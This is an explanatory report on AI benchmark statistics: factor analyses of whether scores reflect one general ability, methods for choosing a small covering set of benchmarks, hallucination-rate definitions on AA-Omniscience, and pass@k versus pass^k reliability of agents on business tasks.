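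Kearns goes further, arguing that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a statistical model that lets size influence the factors, two large factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the common variance. But this model also rescales the scores, stretching differences near chance and near 100%. Rescaling without the size term gives almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the split doesn't come from accounting for size. A similar rescaling in Zhu's data instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

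Kearns also used the new model to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Even a clear success wouldn't prove that general ability is an illusion, because making a model larger may be one of the ways developers increase general ability. Removing the effect of size would then remove some of the ability too.

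### Why several factors can predict better than one index

The rule kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks in Zhu's study don't form a factor of their own. If the analysis extracts three factors anyway, they group together, but that group also includes some of the other benchmarks, such as the knowledge test AA-Omniscience.

Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu estimated the factors without the hidden benchmark or the models being predicted. The three factors reduced the mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is about a sixth of the error left by the plain average. They also raised the share of variation explained from 77% to 81%. The gain was just as large with one configuration per model.

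Both results can hold because a second ability can be too small to count as a factor and still improve predictions, as the table of five models shows. The difference between mathematics and agentic work accounts for only 9% of the variance, so the random-data rule would discard it. But predicting a model's Maths 2 score from Maths 1 alone gives a typical error of about 3 points, compared with about 6 when using the average of the other three tests.

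The rule is also very strict when one component dominates. In Zhu's data, the first component leaves only 2.47 of the 12 units for the other 11 components. The second would have needed 1.57 of those, or 64%, to pass, so its failure is weak evidence that there is no second ability.

The better predictions aren't conclusive either. Some of the gain may come from better weighting, because a plain average counts every benchmark equally, and a weighted average that favoured the more precise benchmarks could beat it even if there were only one ability. The predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, so the test doesn't show what the economic group adds to the academic one. The average gain was slightly larger for the eight benchmarks that aren't economic, at 0.048, so whatever the plain average misses isn't specific to economic work.

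The result also depends on the prediction method. The gain of 0.037 comes from ridge regression, a linear method, and another linear method gave almost the same gain. With two methods based on decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits, three factors did much worse than the average, increasing the error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they fit the data better. That is reasonable, since a tree can only approximate a weighted sum in steps and needs many cases to do it well. But Zhu's plan didn't specify a method, so the gain is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

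### Counting independent signals

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a quick way to estimate how many independent signals a set of scores carries. They call it effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = (sum of component sizes)²/(sum of squared component sizes)

This measure ranges from 1 for a single component to 4 for four equally large ones. In the table of five models, the components account for 89.7%, 9.0%, 0.9% and 0.4% of the variance, which gives 1.2. By this measure, the four tests therefore carry little more than one signal, even though the second component was useful for prediction.

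On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, six benchmarks carried the equivalent of about 1.7 independent signals across 4,576 models. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96, and dropping MMLU-Pro barely changed the number of signals. But when Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks randomly, a different model came first 38% of the time. One dimension can explain most of the variation among thousands of models while smaller differences decide which top model ranks first.

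Effective dimensionality can greatly overstate the number of signals when researchers calculate it from individual questions. BigCodeBench, a programming test with 1,140 tasks, had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only 8 or 9 of its components were larger than random data would produce, and only 2 or 3 reappeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves. Random error inflates the measure because it differs on every question and so looks like many small independent signals.

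The count varies with the strength of the models, which is the most relevant result for a buyer. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and analysed 500 models at a time. The count fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the best models come from developers with different priorities, such as reasoning or following instructions. Noise could account for some of the rise, and the leaderboard doesn't include the closed models that lead today. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the best models differ along only one dimension because models in general do.

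### What a set of benchmarks can't show

No analysis of benchmark scores can detect an ability that none of the benchmarks test. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who measured noise in evaluations) argues this geometrically. Each model has a position in a space of abilities, and each benchmark measures that position along one direction. Benchmarks that correlate strongly point in similar directions, so 12 of them may cover only a few. Two models can therefore have the same scores but differ in a direction that no benchmark covers, and adding questions to the existing benchmarks won't reveal the difference.

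That much is sound, but Wang's estimates of the size of the blind spot are not. For a set of 12 benchmarks and the stronger half of 295 models, Wang calculates that differences of up to 27.6 standardised units could go unnoticed, 385 times the gap between the top two models. But in the same calculation, all the models lie within 7.3 units of the centre, so no two can be more than 14.6 units apart, and a limit of 27.6 doesn't exclude any difference that could occur between them.

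Wang also estimates a 38% to 49% chance that the top two models would change places if hidden abilities counted. This estimate depends on the number of abilities, which Wang puts at anywhere from 6 to 184, and on how evenly models' differences are spread across them. Wang's main text describes an even spread as the case in which rankings are most reliable, but the simulations in the appendix show the opposite. When Wang ranked simulated models on one half of the benchmarks and then on the other, the order of the top two changed 78% of the time with an even spread and 31% with the spread in the real data.

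In a more direct test using the real scores, Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the model that led on one set didn't lead on the other. Hidden abilities could cause this, but so could random error, since the leading scores were very close. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a narrow lead on six benchmarks.

### The best case for each reading

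The evidence for one ability is that a single number predicts scores on very different tasks well. In Zhu's data, an average of the other benchmarks accounts for 77% of the variation in scores on simulated paid work. Much of the agreement between tests remains after Kearns controls for model size, and one factor remains after Zhu controls for release date. The smaller factors are much less stable and can change when researchers rescale the scores. A plausible mechanism is that general training raises one underlying ability. Epoch AI recalls that training on general web text once improved language models on many tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

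Scores would also rise together if models had several abilities and developers worked on each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, and a large company can pay for specialised training data in every field. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" one with a single ability, and regards Claudiness as weak evidence for it. Zhu's prediction results are somewhat stronger evidence, because three factors predicted scores better than the average did on 11 of the 12 benchmarks under ridge regression. After the date adjustment, the three factors can also be interpreted as agentic work, academic knowledge and hard reasoning, although they correlate with each other.

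If a developer worked on only one skill, the model's other scores should rise too if benchmarks reflect a single ability, but not necessarily if they reflect several. Leaderboards can't show whether this happens, because developers usually work on many skills at once. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't trained on and checking whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

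### Comparing models released in the same months

A buyer can choose well without knowing why scores rise together, but has to be careful about which models the evidence comes from. When two candidates came out a year apart, the newer one will often be better at almost everything, and a single index will show it. When they came out in the same months, the date trend can't separate them. If two benchmarks have a correlation r with each other, and each has a correlation d with release date, the correlation that remains after removing the date trend is:

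(r − d²)/(1 − d²)

With Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, and d² set to the first factor's 0.505, this gives 0.58. Two benchmarks would then put about 70% of model pairs in the same order, down from about 80%. The fall is probably smaller, since single benchmarks are likely to follow release date less closely than the factor does. The estimate is also rough because Zhu subtracted a trend from models of different ages and didn't study a group released together.

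An overall index is therefore still useful for shortlisting recent models, but a buyer should choose from the shortlist by scores on the benchmarks closest to the job. For work that depends on specialist knowledge, for example, Claude Opus 5.5's eight-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond is much more informative than its one-point lead on the Intelligence Index.

A model's lead on one benchmark may reflect something specific to that test, so the buyer should check whether the model also leads on a second test of the same skill. Astra, for example, leads on both CritPt v2 and Terminal-Bench-Science. If no benchmark resembles the job, the buyer needs to try the shortlisted models on samples of the work.

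## Choosing a small set of benchmarks that covers the subjects

There are too many benchmarks for a buyer to run or follow them all. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, May 2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but these covered only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Researchers usually treat the choice of benchmarks as a prediction problem. They pick k benchmarks, run a new model on only those, and predict its scores on the rest. The best set gives the smallest prediction errors.

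### Facility location and greedy selection

One way to compare sets is facility location, which takes its name from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, applied it to benchmarks. It credits each benchmark with its correlation with its best stand-in among the chosen ones. A chosen benchmark is its own stand-in, with a correlation of 1, and negative correlations count as 0:

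facility location score = sum over all benchmarks of the highest correlation with a chosen benchmark

Suppose a buyer has four tests. The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.9 with each other. The knowledge test correlates at 0.6 with both mathematics tests. The long-form test correlates at 0.5 with both mathematics tests and at 0.4 with the knowledge test. Choosing only the first mathematics test gives a score of 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.0.

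Greedy selection starts with the best single test and then keeps adding the one that raises the score most:

| Step | Gain from Maths 1 | Gain from Maths 2 | Gain from knowledge | Gain from long-form | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Maths 1 (tied) |
| 2 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Long-form |
| 3 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | – | Knowledge |
| 4 | – | 0.1 | – | – | Maths 2 |

The second mathematics test comes last because the first already represents it at 0.9, so adding it gains only 0.1.

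Greedy selection can miss the best set, but it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best score. A new test helps only where it beats the best stand-in already in the set, so its gain can never grow as the set grows. Adding all k members of the best possible set to the current one would close the whole gap to the best score, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it alone. Greedy selection picks the test with the largest gain, so each step closes at least that much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or 37%.

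This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For two tests, it is 75% of the best score, or about 2.6 out of 3.5 in the example. Even the worst pair, the two mathematics tests, scores 3.1, because each chosen test earns a full point for itself. In practice, greedy selection does much better than its guarantee. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compared it with an exhaustive search for sets of three and found that greedy selection reached at least 98.8% of the best score on average.

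### Explained variance, entropy and mutual information

Facility location counts only the single best stand-in for each benchmark, but two tests together may predict a third better than either does alone. Explained variance allows for this by adding up, across all benchmarks, the share of the variance in each one's scores that a linear regression on all the chosen benchmarks would explain. In the example, Maths 1 and the long-form test together explain 81% of the variance in Maths 2 and 37% in the knowledge test, an average of 59%. Maths 1 and the knowledge test explain an average of 54% of the variance in the other two. Greedy selection by explained variance therefore takes the long-form test second, as facility location does, and the rest of the order is also the same.

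Smola calls these two measures coverage objectives because they measure how well a set predicts every benchmark. Two older measures, entropy and mutual information, come from the problem of placing sensors, such as thermometers in a building. Entropy measures how uncertain the chosen scores are as a group, so after the first pick, maximizing it means adding the benchmark that the chosen ones predict worst. Mutual information measures how much the chosen scores reduce uncertainty about the others, but maximizing it means first picking the benchmark that all the others together predict best.

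A benchmark whose scores can be predicted from the others may not predict the others well. Selecting by mutual information from a table that Smola pooled from nine leaderboards usually picked the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, first. The other benchmarks together explained an estimated 95% of its variance, but it explained only 17% of theirs, compared with 53% for MMLU's astronomy questions.

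### Results on eleven tables of scores

Smola compared the methods on 11 tables of public scores. In each of 50 trials, a program used about nine tenths of the models to estimate the correlations and choose benchmarks, then predicted the remaining models' scores. The results are given as R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting each benchmark's average. For sets of five:

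| Table of scores | Size | Facility location | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 models, 57 subjects | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (text-embedding tasks) | 263 models, 56 tasks | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards, pooled | 118 models, 114 benchmarks | 0.614 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 83 models, 49 benchmarks | 0.053 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

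Across all 11 tables and sets of three, five and ten, facility location was never significantly worse than entropy or mutual information, and it was significantly better than each in 15 of 32 comparisons. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six comparisons, but by at most 0.005. The first version of the paper recommended mutual information. Smola withdrew that advice after finding that mutual information led entropy only because rounding errors had broken an exact tie.

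On MMLU, facility location chose the same five subjects in every trial: professional psychology, miscellaneous, elementary mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. They explained about 92% of the variance in the other 52. Five random subjects explained 89%, so careful selection added only 3 points. It helped more when choosing a single subject, which explained 86% of the variance, compared with 75% for a random one. MMLU is also an easy case, because all its subjects use the same format and thousands of models have scores on every one. The pooled leaderboards are closer to the choice a buyer faces, and on them facility location's lead over random choice wasn't significant for sets of five.

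Picking the tests that correlate best with all the others is not a good way to choose a small set. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) treats a test with a high average rank correlation as an "anchor" that can represent others in its field, which is reasonable when choosing a single test. But when Smola picked the five MMLU subjects with the highest average correlations, they explained 87.5% of the variance, less than five random subjects did, because they mostly duplicated each other.

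A buyer needs the set to work for models that don't exist yet. Smola chose five benchmarks using the 30 models in the first release of HELM Lite, a general test suite, and predicted the scores of 61 later models. Choosing them by facility location gave an R² of 0.72, against 0.51 for mutual information and 0.38 for random choice. Some of that accuracy came from detecting that newer models scored differently as a group. When the baseline was the new models' own average, facility location's R² fell to 0.37. With Epoch AI's data split at January 2025, no method predicted scores better than the new models' average did. This is a bad sign for frontier models, since new models in that data score far above old ones.

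The number of questions in each subject can also change which subjects to choose. With a budget of 1% of MMLU's questions, about 140, choosing subjects by gain per question gave an R² of 0.84. Random choice gave 0.71, and following the ordinary greedy order while skipping any subject that didn't fit gave 0.37. Choosing the subjects with the fewest questions first did slightly better than gain per question at three of the seven budgets. Accounting for question counts also halves the guaranteed minimum, to about 32% of the best score.

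### Why selection failed on BenchPress

On BenchPress, a table of scores from papers and developers' reports, no method was significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. Only a third of the scores were available, so many pairs of benchmarks had few models in common. The five benchmarks selected by explained variance would have had an R² of 0.76 if the estimated correlations had been right, but their actual R² was −0.09, which is worse than predicting averages.

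Luck can easily produce high correlations when few models share scores. If two tests are unrelated, five models will still give a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 4% of the time. With 100 unrelated candidates, at least one will almost certainly pass that mark, and a method that looks for high correlations will find it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point to GDPval, the test of workplace tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web search, which have a correlation of 0.99 but only five models in common. Selection also failed on the pooled leaderboards when Smola estimated the correlations from only about a dozen models. Facility location's R² fell from 0.61 to 0.14, the same as random choice.

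Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who developed BenchPress, report much better results with their own method on a larger version of the table, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They stretch percentage scores near 0 and 100, where small differences matter more. They then predict each missing score from an overall level, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark, and a correction based on two hidden factors. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting the benchmark's average.

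They also used greedy selection to find the five benchmarks that best predict the rest: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, a rating on Codeforces programming contests, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. These gave a median error of 3.93 points. Restricting the choice to cheap tests raised the error to 4.55, and trying all 53,130 sets of five cheap tests lowered it only to 4.47.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose and tested their sets on the same table and counted the five chosen scores as predictions with no error, while Smola predicted models that had played no part in the choice. A median also ignores the size of the worst errors, which R² weights heavily. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's trial on 27 models is a fairer check. It used only data from older models plus five randomly chosen scores for each new model, and the median error was 4.8 points. So a few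 scores are enough to place a new model roughly, but there is little evidence that a set carefully chosen from such a sparse table does this better than a random one.

### A set that predicts well may not separate the leaders

An error of 4 or 5 points is small when models range from 20% to 90%, but it is as large as the gaps between the leaders, such as the four points between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their completed table ordered 83.8% of all model pairs correctly, and 92.1% of the pairs that were at least five points apart. Given the number of pairs in each group, this implies that it ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, which is close to chance. This is a rough estimate, because both percentages are medians across benchmarks. The predicted top 10% of models on a benchmark included a median of 72.4% of the true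 top 10%.

The cheap set has the same weakness. It consists of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (a coding test), MATH-500 and the 2026 AIME. MATH-500 and the AIME no longer separate the leaders, and GPQA Diamond barely does. A buyer choosing between Opus and Astra would learn very little from the set. It predicts the scores in the table well because the models there range from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to GPT-5.5, and these five tests separate strong models from weak ones.

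Recalculating the correlations with only the leading models doesn't solve this, because there are too few of them. Amin compared nine models with scores on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The correlation between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond was 0.65 (95% interval roughly −0.02 to 0.92), and between GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam it was 0.89 (roughly 0.54 to 0.98). In the four-test example, the long-form test came before the knowledge test because of the difference between correlations of 0.5 and 0.6, which is too small to detect with nine models.

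A good prediction of the average can also hide errors in single subjects. If a small set overestimates a model's mathematics score by five points and underestimates its knowledge score by five, the errors cancel in the average. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the error for each subject as well as overall. They also avoid the shortage of shared scores by selecting individual questions based on their text. They chose between 70 and 200 questions that best represented the rest of the 61,498 in 35 benchmarks, and their method preserved models' scores better than 12 alternatives. But 200 questions are far too few to rank the leading models, since detecting a four-point gap takes about 1,100 even in a paired comparison.

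### Tests unlike all the others

In the four-test example, the long-form test came second although it predicts the others worst. Its entire gain of 0.5 was credit for representing itself. A fifth test of pure noise, with a correlation of 0 with every other test, would gain a full point and come second instead. This matters less in a large collection, where a benchmark that represents others well also gets credit for dozens of them. But with only a few varied tests, facility location has the same fault that Smola found in entropy.

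Partial noise can also move a test up in greedy selection. If the long-form test's true correlation with mathematics were 0.7, but only half the variation in its scores reflected real differences between models, the observed correlation would be 0.7 × √0.5, or about 0.5. With a precise version of the same test, the gain would be 0.3 and the knowledge test would come second.

A benchmark can also be independent of the others because it measures something they miss. Sha and Zhao found that removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, from the Open LLM Leaderboard changed their count of independent signals by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark, and they call it irreplaceable. But part of IFEval's independence may come from some models having been trained for it more than others. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites a finding from IFBench, a test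 of the same skill, that models trained on a small set of instructions were poor at following new kinds of instructions.

Comparing random halves of the test can rule out noise, and fresh questions on the same skill help rule out uneven preparation. If the test passes both checks, its low correlation is a reason to keep it when the buyer's work needs that skill. A company that mostly summarises long contracts should keep a sound long-form test even if its scores predict nothing else, but a company that never does such work would waste money running it.

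### A procedure for choosing the set

The buyer should start by removing tests that don't separate the models under consideration, judging by the spread of their scores relative to noise. In late 2026 this rules out MATH-500, the AIME and FrontierMath Tier 4. This step has to come before any calculation of coverage, or saturated tests will be selected because they predict the scores of weak models. Tests that are still too hard, such as FrontierMath Erdős, can go on a list for later.

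The next step is to choose the subjects the set must cover, which here are mathematics, knowledge and long-form reasoning. This choice shouldn't be based on correlations, because a subject may be essential to the work even if other tests predict scores on it well on average. For knowledge, the 500 knowledge questions in HLE-Diamond are a good choice. For long-form work, AA-Briefcase tests writing and GDP.pdf tests reading, though most of the leading models have similar scores on both.

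No single mathematics test clearly ranks the leading models, so it makes sense to combine two. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that greedy selection sometimes picks two contests from the same series, which they attribute to averaging out noise. If Riemann-bench scores come from 125 different problems, a paired comparison can reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. Adding the 285 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 would lower this to about 5 points. If the leaders are still too close to separate, the buyer should record a tie in mathematics and compare the models on the other subjects.

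Coverage comes third. The buyer starts facility location with the required tests already chosen, which keeps its gains well behaved, and adds others in order of gain per dollar until the budget is spent. In the four-test example, the required subjects fill three places, leaving only a choice between the two mathematics tests. They tie on coverage, so the buyer should take the one that separates the leaders better. The correlations should come from as many recent models as possible. If only a dozen models have scores on all the tests, the calculation isn't worth doing, and the buyer can choose by subject and price.

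The calculation has to include benchmarks for every kind of work that matters, even if none of them is likely to be chosen. Smola left out whole groups of benchmarks, such as one type of text-embedding task, and chose sets from the rest. On MTEB and the pooled leaderboards, these sets predicted the missing group no better than random sets did.

Finally, the buyer should repeat the first three steps when important new models come out. A test that separated the leaders in October may be saturated by January, and one set aside for later may have become useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their five tests as a recommendation for one version of the table. It also helps to run a new model occasionally on a few tests outside the set. If the set predicts those scores badly, the old correlations no longer hold.

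### If developers optimise for the chosen tests

A small published set gives developers a clear target. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares a leaderboard to an election in which tasks are the voters and models the candidates, so training on a benchmark's data amounts to manipulating the vote. A developer who wanted to do this would have fewer tests to train on if the set had three instead of thirty. The target can also influence developers who don't cheat. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models a benchmark's designer as an employer who can reward only what is measured, and developers as workers who move their effort towards it.

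Some evidence suggests that the effect has been small so far. Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated capability on benchmarks that developers were likely to optimise for with their estimated capability on other benchmarks. The difference was only 0.12 units on their scale and wasn't statistically significant. But they studied benchmarks in general use up to 2025, and developers would have a stronger incentive to optimise for a few tests that decide large contracts.

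Smola checked whether contamination would distort the selection. In the most severe simulation, 30% of models gained a fifth of the score range on one benchmark, and neither facility location nor explained variance ever put that benchmark among its first five picks. Inflating some models' scores weakens the benchmark's correlations with the others, which makes it a worse stand-in for them. This protects the choice of benchmarks, but contamination can still inflate the scores that models later earn on them. The protection might also fail if every developer trained for the same benchmark, because the correlations could then stay high.

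Rotating the tests is a better defence, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Smola repeated the selection on the pooled leaderboards with random samples of 80% of the models, the sets typically shared only about one of their five benchmarks but predicted scores just as well. A buyer can therefore keep several suitable tests for each subject and use a different one each time, without announcing which comes next. Private tests suit this best. Smola also recommends occasionally running the full collection, which would reveal a model that does well on the chosen tests and poorly on the rest.

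## Measuring reliability through false answers and repeated runs

A model can score highest on mathematics and knowledge benchmarks and still be unreliable. It may make up an answer when it should decline to give one, or fail a task that it completed in an earlier run. Testing for made-up answers requires questions that a model is allowed to decline, and testing for repeatability requires running the same task many times.

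### Correct, false and declined answers

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions about business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A model answers each one once, in its own words and without tools, so it has to rely on memory. It can also decline. Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three scores based on these counts:

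accuracy = correct/all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect/(incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model got right, so it is much higher than the share of all questions that the model answered falsely. That share is:

false answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

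Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Its accuracy follows from these two numbers, as (0.48 + 0.50)/(1 + 0.50), or 65%. It therefore missed 35% of the questions and gave a false answer to half of those, or 17% of the total. The table gives the same calculation for other leading models in November 2026:

| Model and effort level | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | False answers, share of all questions | Net score |
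|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | about 69% | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | probably at least 68% | probably at most 19% | probably at least 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 65% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 59% | 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | at most 46 |

The entries for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are limits. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so Astra presumably did at least as well as the older Fable 5.1. At the start of November, the third-highest net score was 46, and Argon wasn't in the top three. Since its hallucination rate was 4%, Argon must have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly, and declined or only partly answered at least about half.

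Out of 1,000 questions, Opus would get about 653 right and 173 wrong, and Carbon 586 right and 46 wrong. A buyer who switched from Opus to Carbon would lose about 67 correct answers and avoid 127 false ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. The net score treats a false answer as doing as much harm as a correct one does good, so guessing is worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure. If a false answer did three times as much harm, guessing would be worthwhile only when the model was more than 75% sure.

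Comparing hallucination rates alone can put two models in the wrong order. A model with 90% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 80% gives false answers to 8% of questions, while one with 30% accuracy and a rate of 20% gives them to 14%. A model can also have a low rate without having much knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

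In the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of missed questions on which the model gave no false answer a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. A model that declined every question would therefore earn 5 index points, a third of what the test can contribute, even though its net score would be 0.

### Why published hallucination rates differ

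Some reports misread the rate as a share of all answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. That definition can't be right, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. The rate is the share of false answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the model gave false answers to 0.46 × 0.88 = 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which matches the reported net score of 13 apart from rounding.

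Models have improved a great deal on this test since it launched in November 2025, when the best ones scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Part of the improvement came from less guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort had a false-answer rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher rate, 59%, but that figure comes from version 1.1 of the test, which has different questions.

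OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company's launch post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. Different denominators explain only part of the gap from 51%. Three Claude configurations led on accuracy at the time, the third with 65%, so Astra missed at least 35% of the questions. It must therefore have given false answers to at least 18% of all questions. Either OpenAI's test was much easier in this respect, or OpenAI counted errors differently. A buyer can compare hallucination rates only when they come from the same test.

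Contamination could lower the rate in future, because Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions. In October, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. The firm had adjusted the public set to give similar results, so the small gap doesn't prove that models hadn't seen the questions. But if later models do much better on the public set, their developers have probably trained on it.

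### Answers based on supplied documents

AA-Omniscience tests a model's memory, but many companies give a model the documents it needs. The model must then be faithful, adding nothing that the documents don't support. Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard tests this by having models summarise a supplied text. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reported in October 2025 that the model ranked second, behind a specialised model at 0.6%. Faithful models aren't necessarily good at other tasks. The same article cited tests in which Gemini 2.0 Flash was weaker than OpenAI's o4-mini at reasoning, mathematics and coding.

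A buyer can't use a rate below 1% on summaries to predict how often the same model would guess without a document. The rate may not apply to longer work either. If a model invents one claim in a thousand, a summary with 10 claims has a 1% chance of containing an invention, but a report with 300 claims has a 26% chance. The legal test Harvey LAB-AA is closer to longer work because its judges check finished documents against the sources.

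An answer can be faithful to its source document and still be false, because the document may be wrong. A company that relies on old or contradictory files needs to test whether the model notices such problems, because a test of faithfulness alone may reward the model for repeating a document's mistakes.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Two measures describe this. If a model solves a particular task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then:

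pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts

pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed

A benchmark's result is the average over its tasks. Suppose one model always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an 80% chance on every task. Both succeed on 80% of single attempts, but they are very different to work with:

| Measure | Always solves 80% of tasks | Solves every task 80% of the time |
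|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

The model with fixed successes suits a buyer who repeats the same kinds of task, because a trial shows which ones to give it and which to leave to people. The other model is better if the buyer can check each result and retry after a failure. If every task comes up only once and nobody checks the results, the two are equally useful. Both also have a 17% chance of completing a chain of eight different tasks drawn at random, so pass^8 doesn't measure how likely a model is to finish a long workflow.

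Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out how to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds c times in N runs of a task, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the unbiased estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(N, k)

With 18 successes in 20 runs, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 55%. A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.9^5, or 59%, but this method's estimates are too high on average. For example, if a task has p = 0.5, its pass^2 is 25%. Over two runs, the model has a 50% chance of one success and a 25% chance of two. The simpler method estimates pass^2 as 25% after one success and 100% after two, so its average estimate is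 0.5 × 25% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5%.

A tester has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because raising the overall success rate to the k-th power would treat every task as equally difficult. Using the overall rate in the example above would give 17% for both models.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, applied these measures to Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for bank and consulting staff. An agent talks to a simulated user, looks things up and changes records, for example to refund part of an order. A run succeeds only if the final database is exactly right, with no unwanted changes, and some tasks also set requirements for the agent's final message. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times. The six with the highest success rates on single attempts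 were:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 58 | 347 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single attempts but second on tasks solved every time, where Claude Opus 5's lead over it is too small to distinguish from noise. Astra is close to the model in the earlier example that always succeeds on the same tasks. Kimi K3 has almost the same single-attempt success rate as Astra, but it solved 94% of the tasks at least once and only 13% every time. A buyer who can't check results should prefer Astra to Kimi K3, after finding out which tasks Astra can do.

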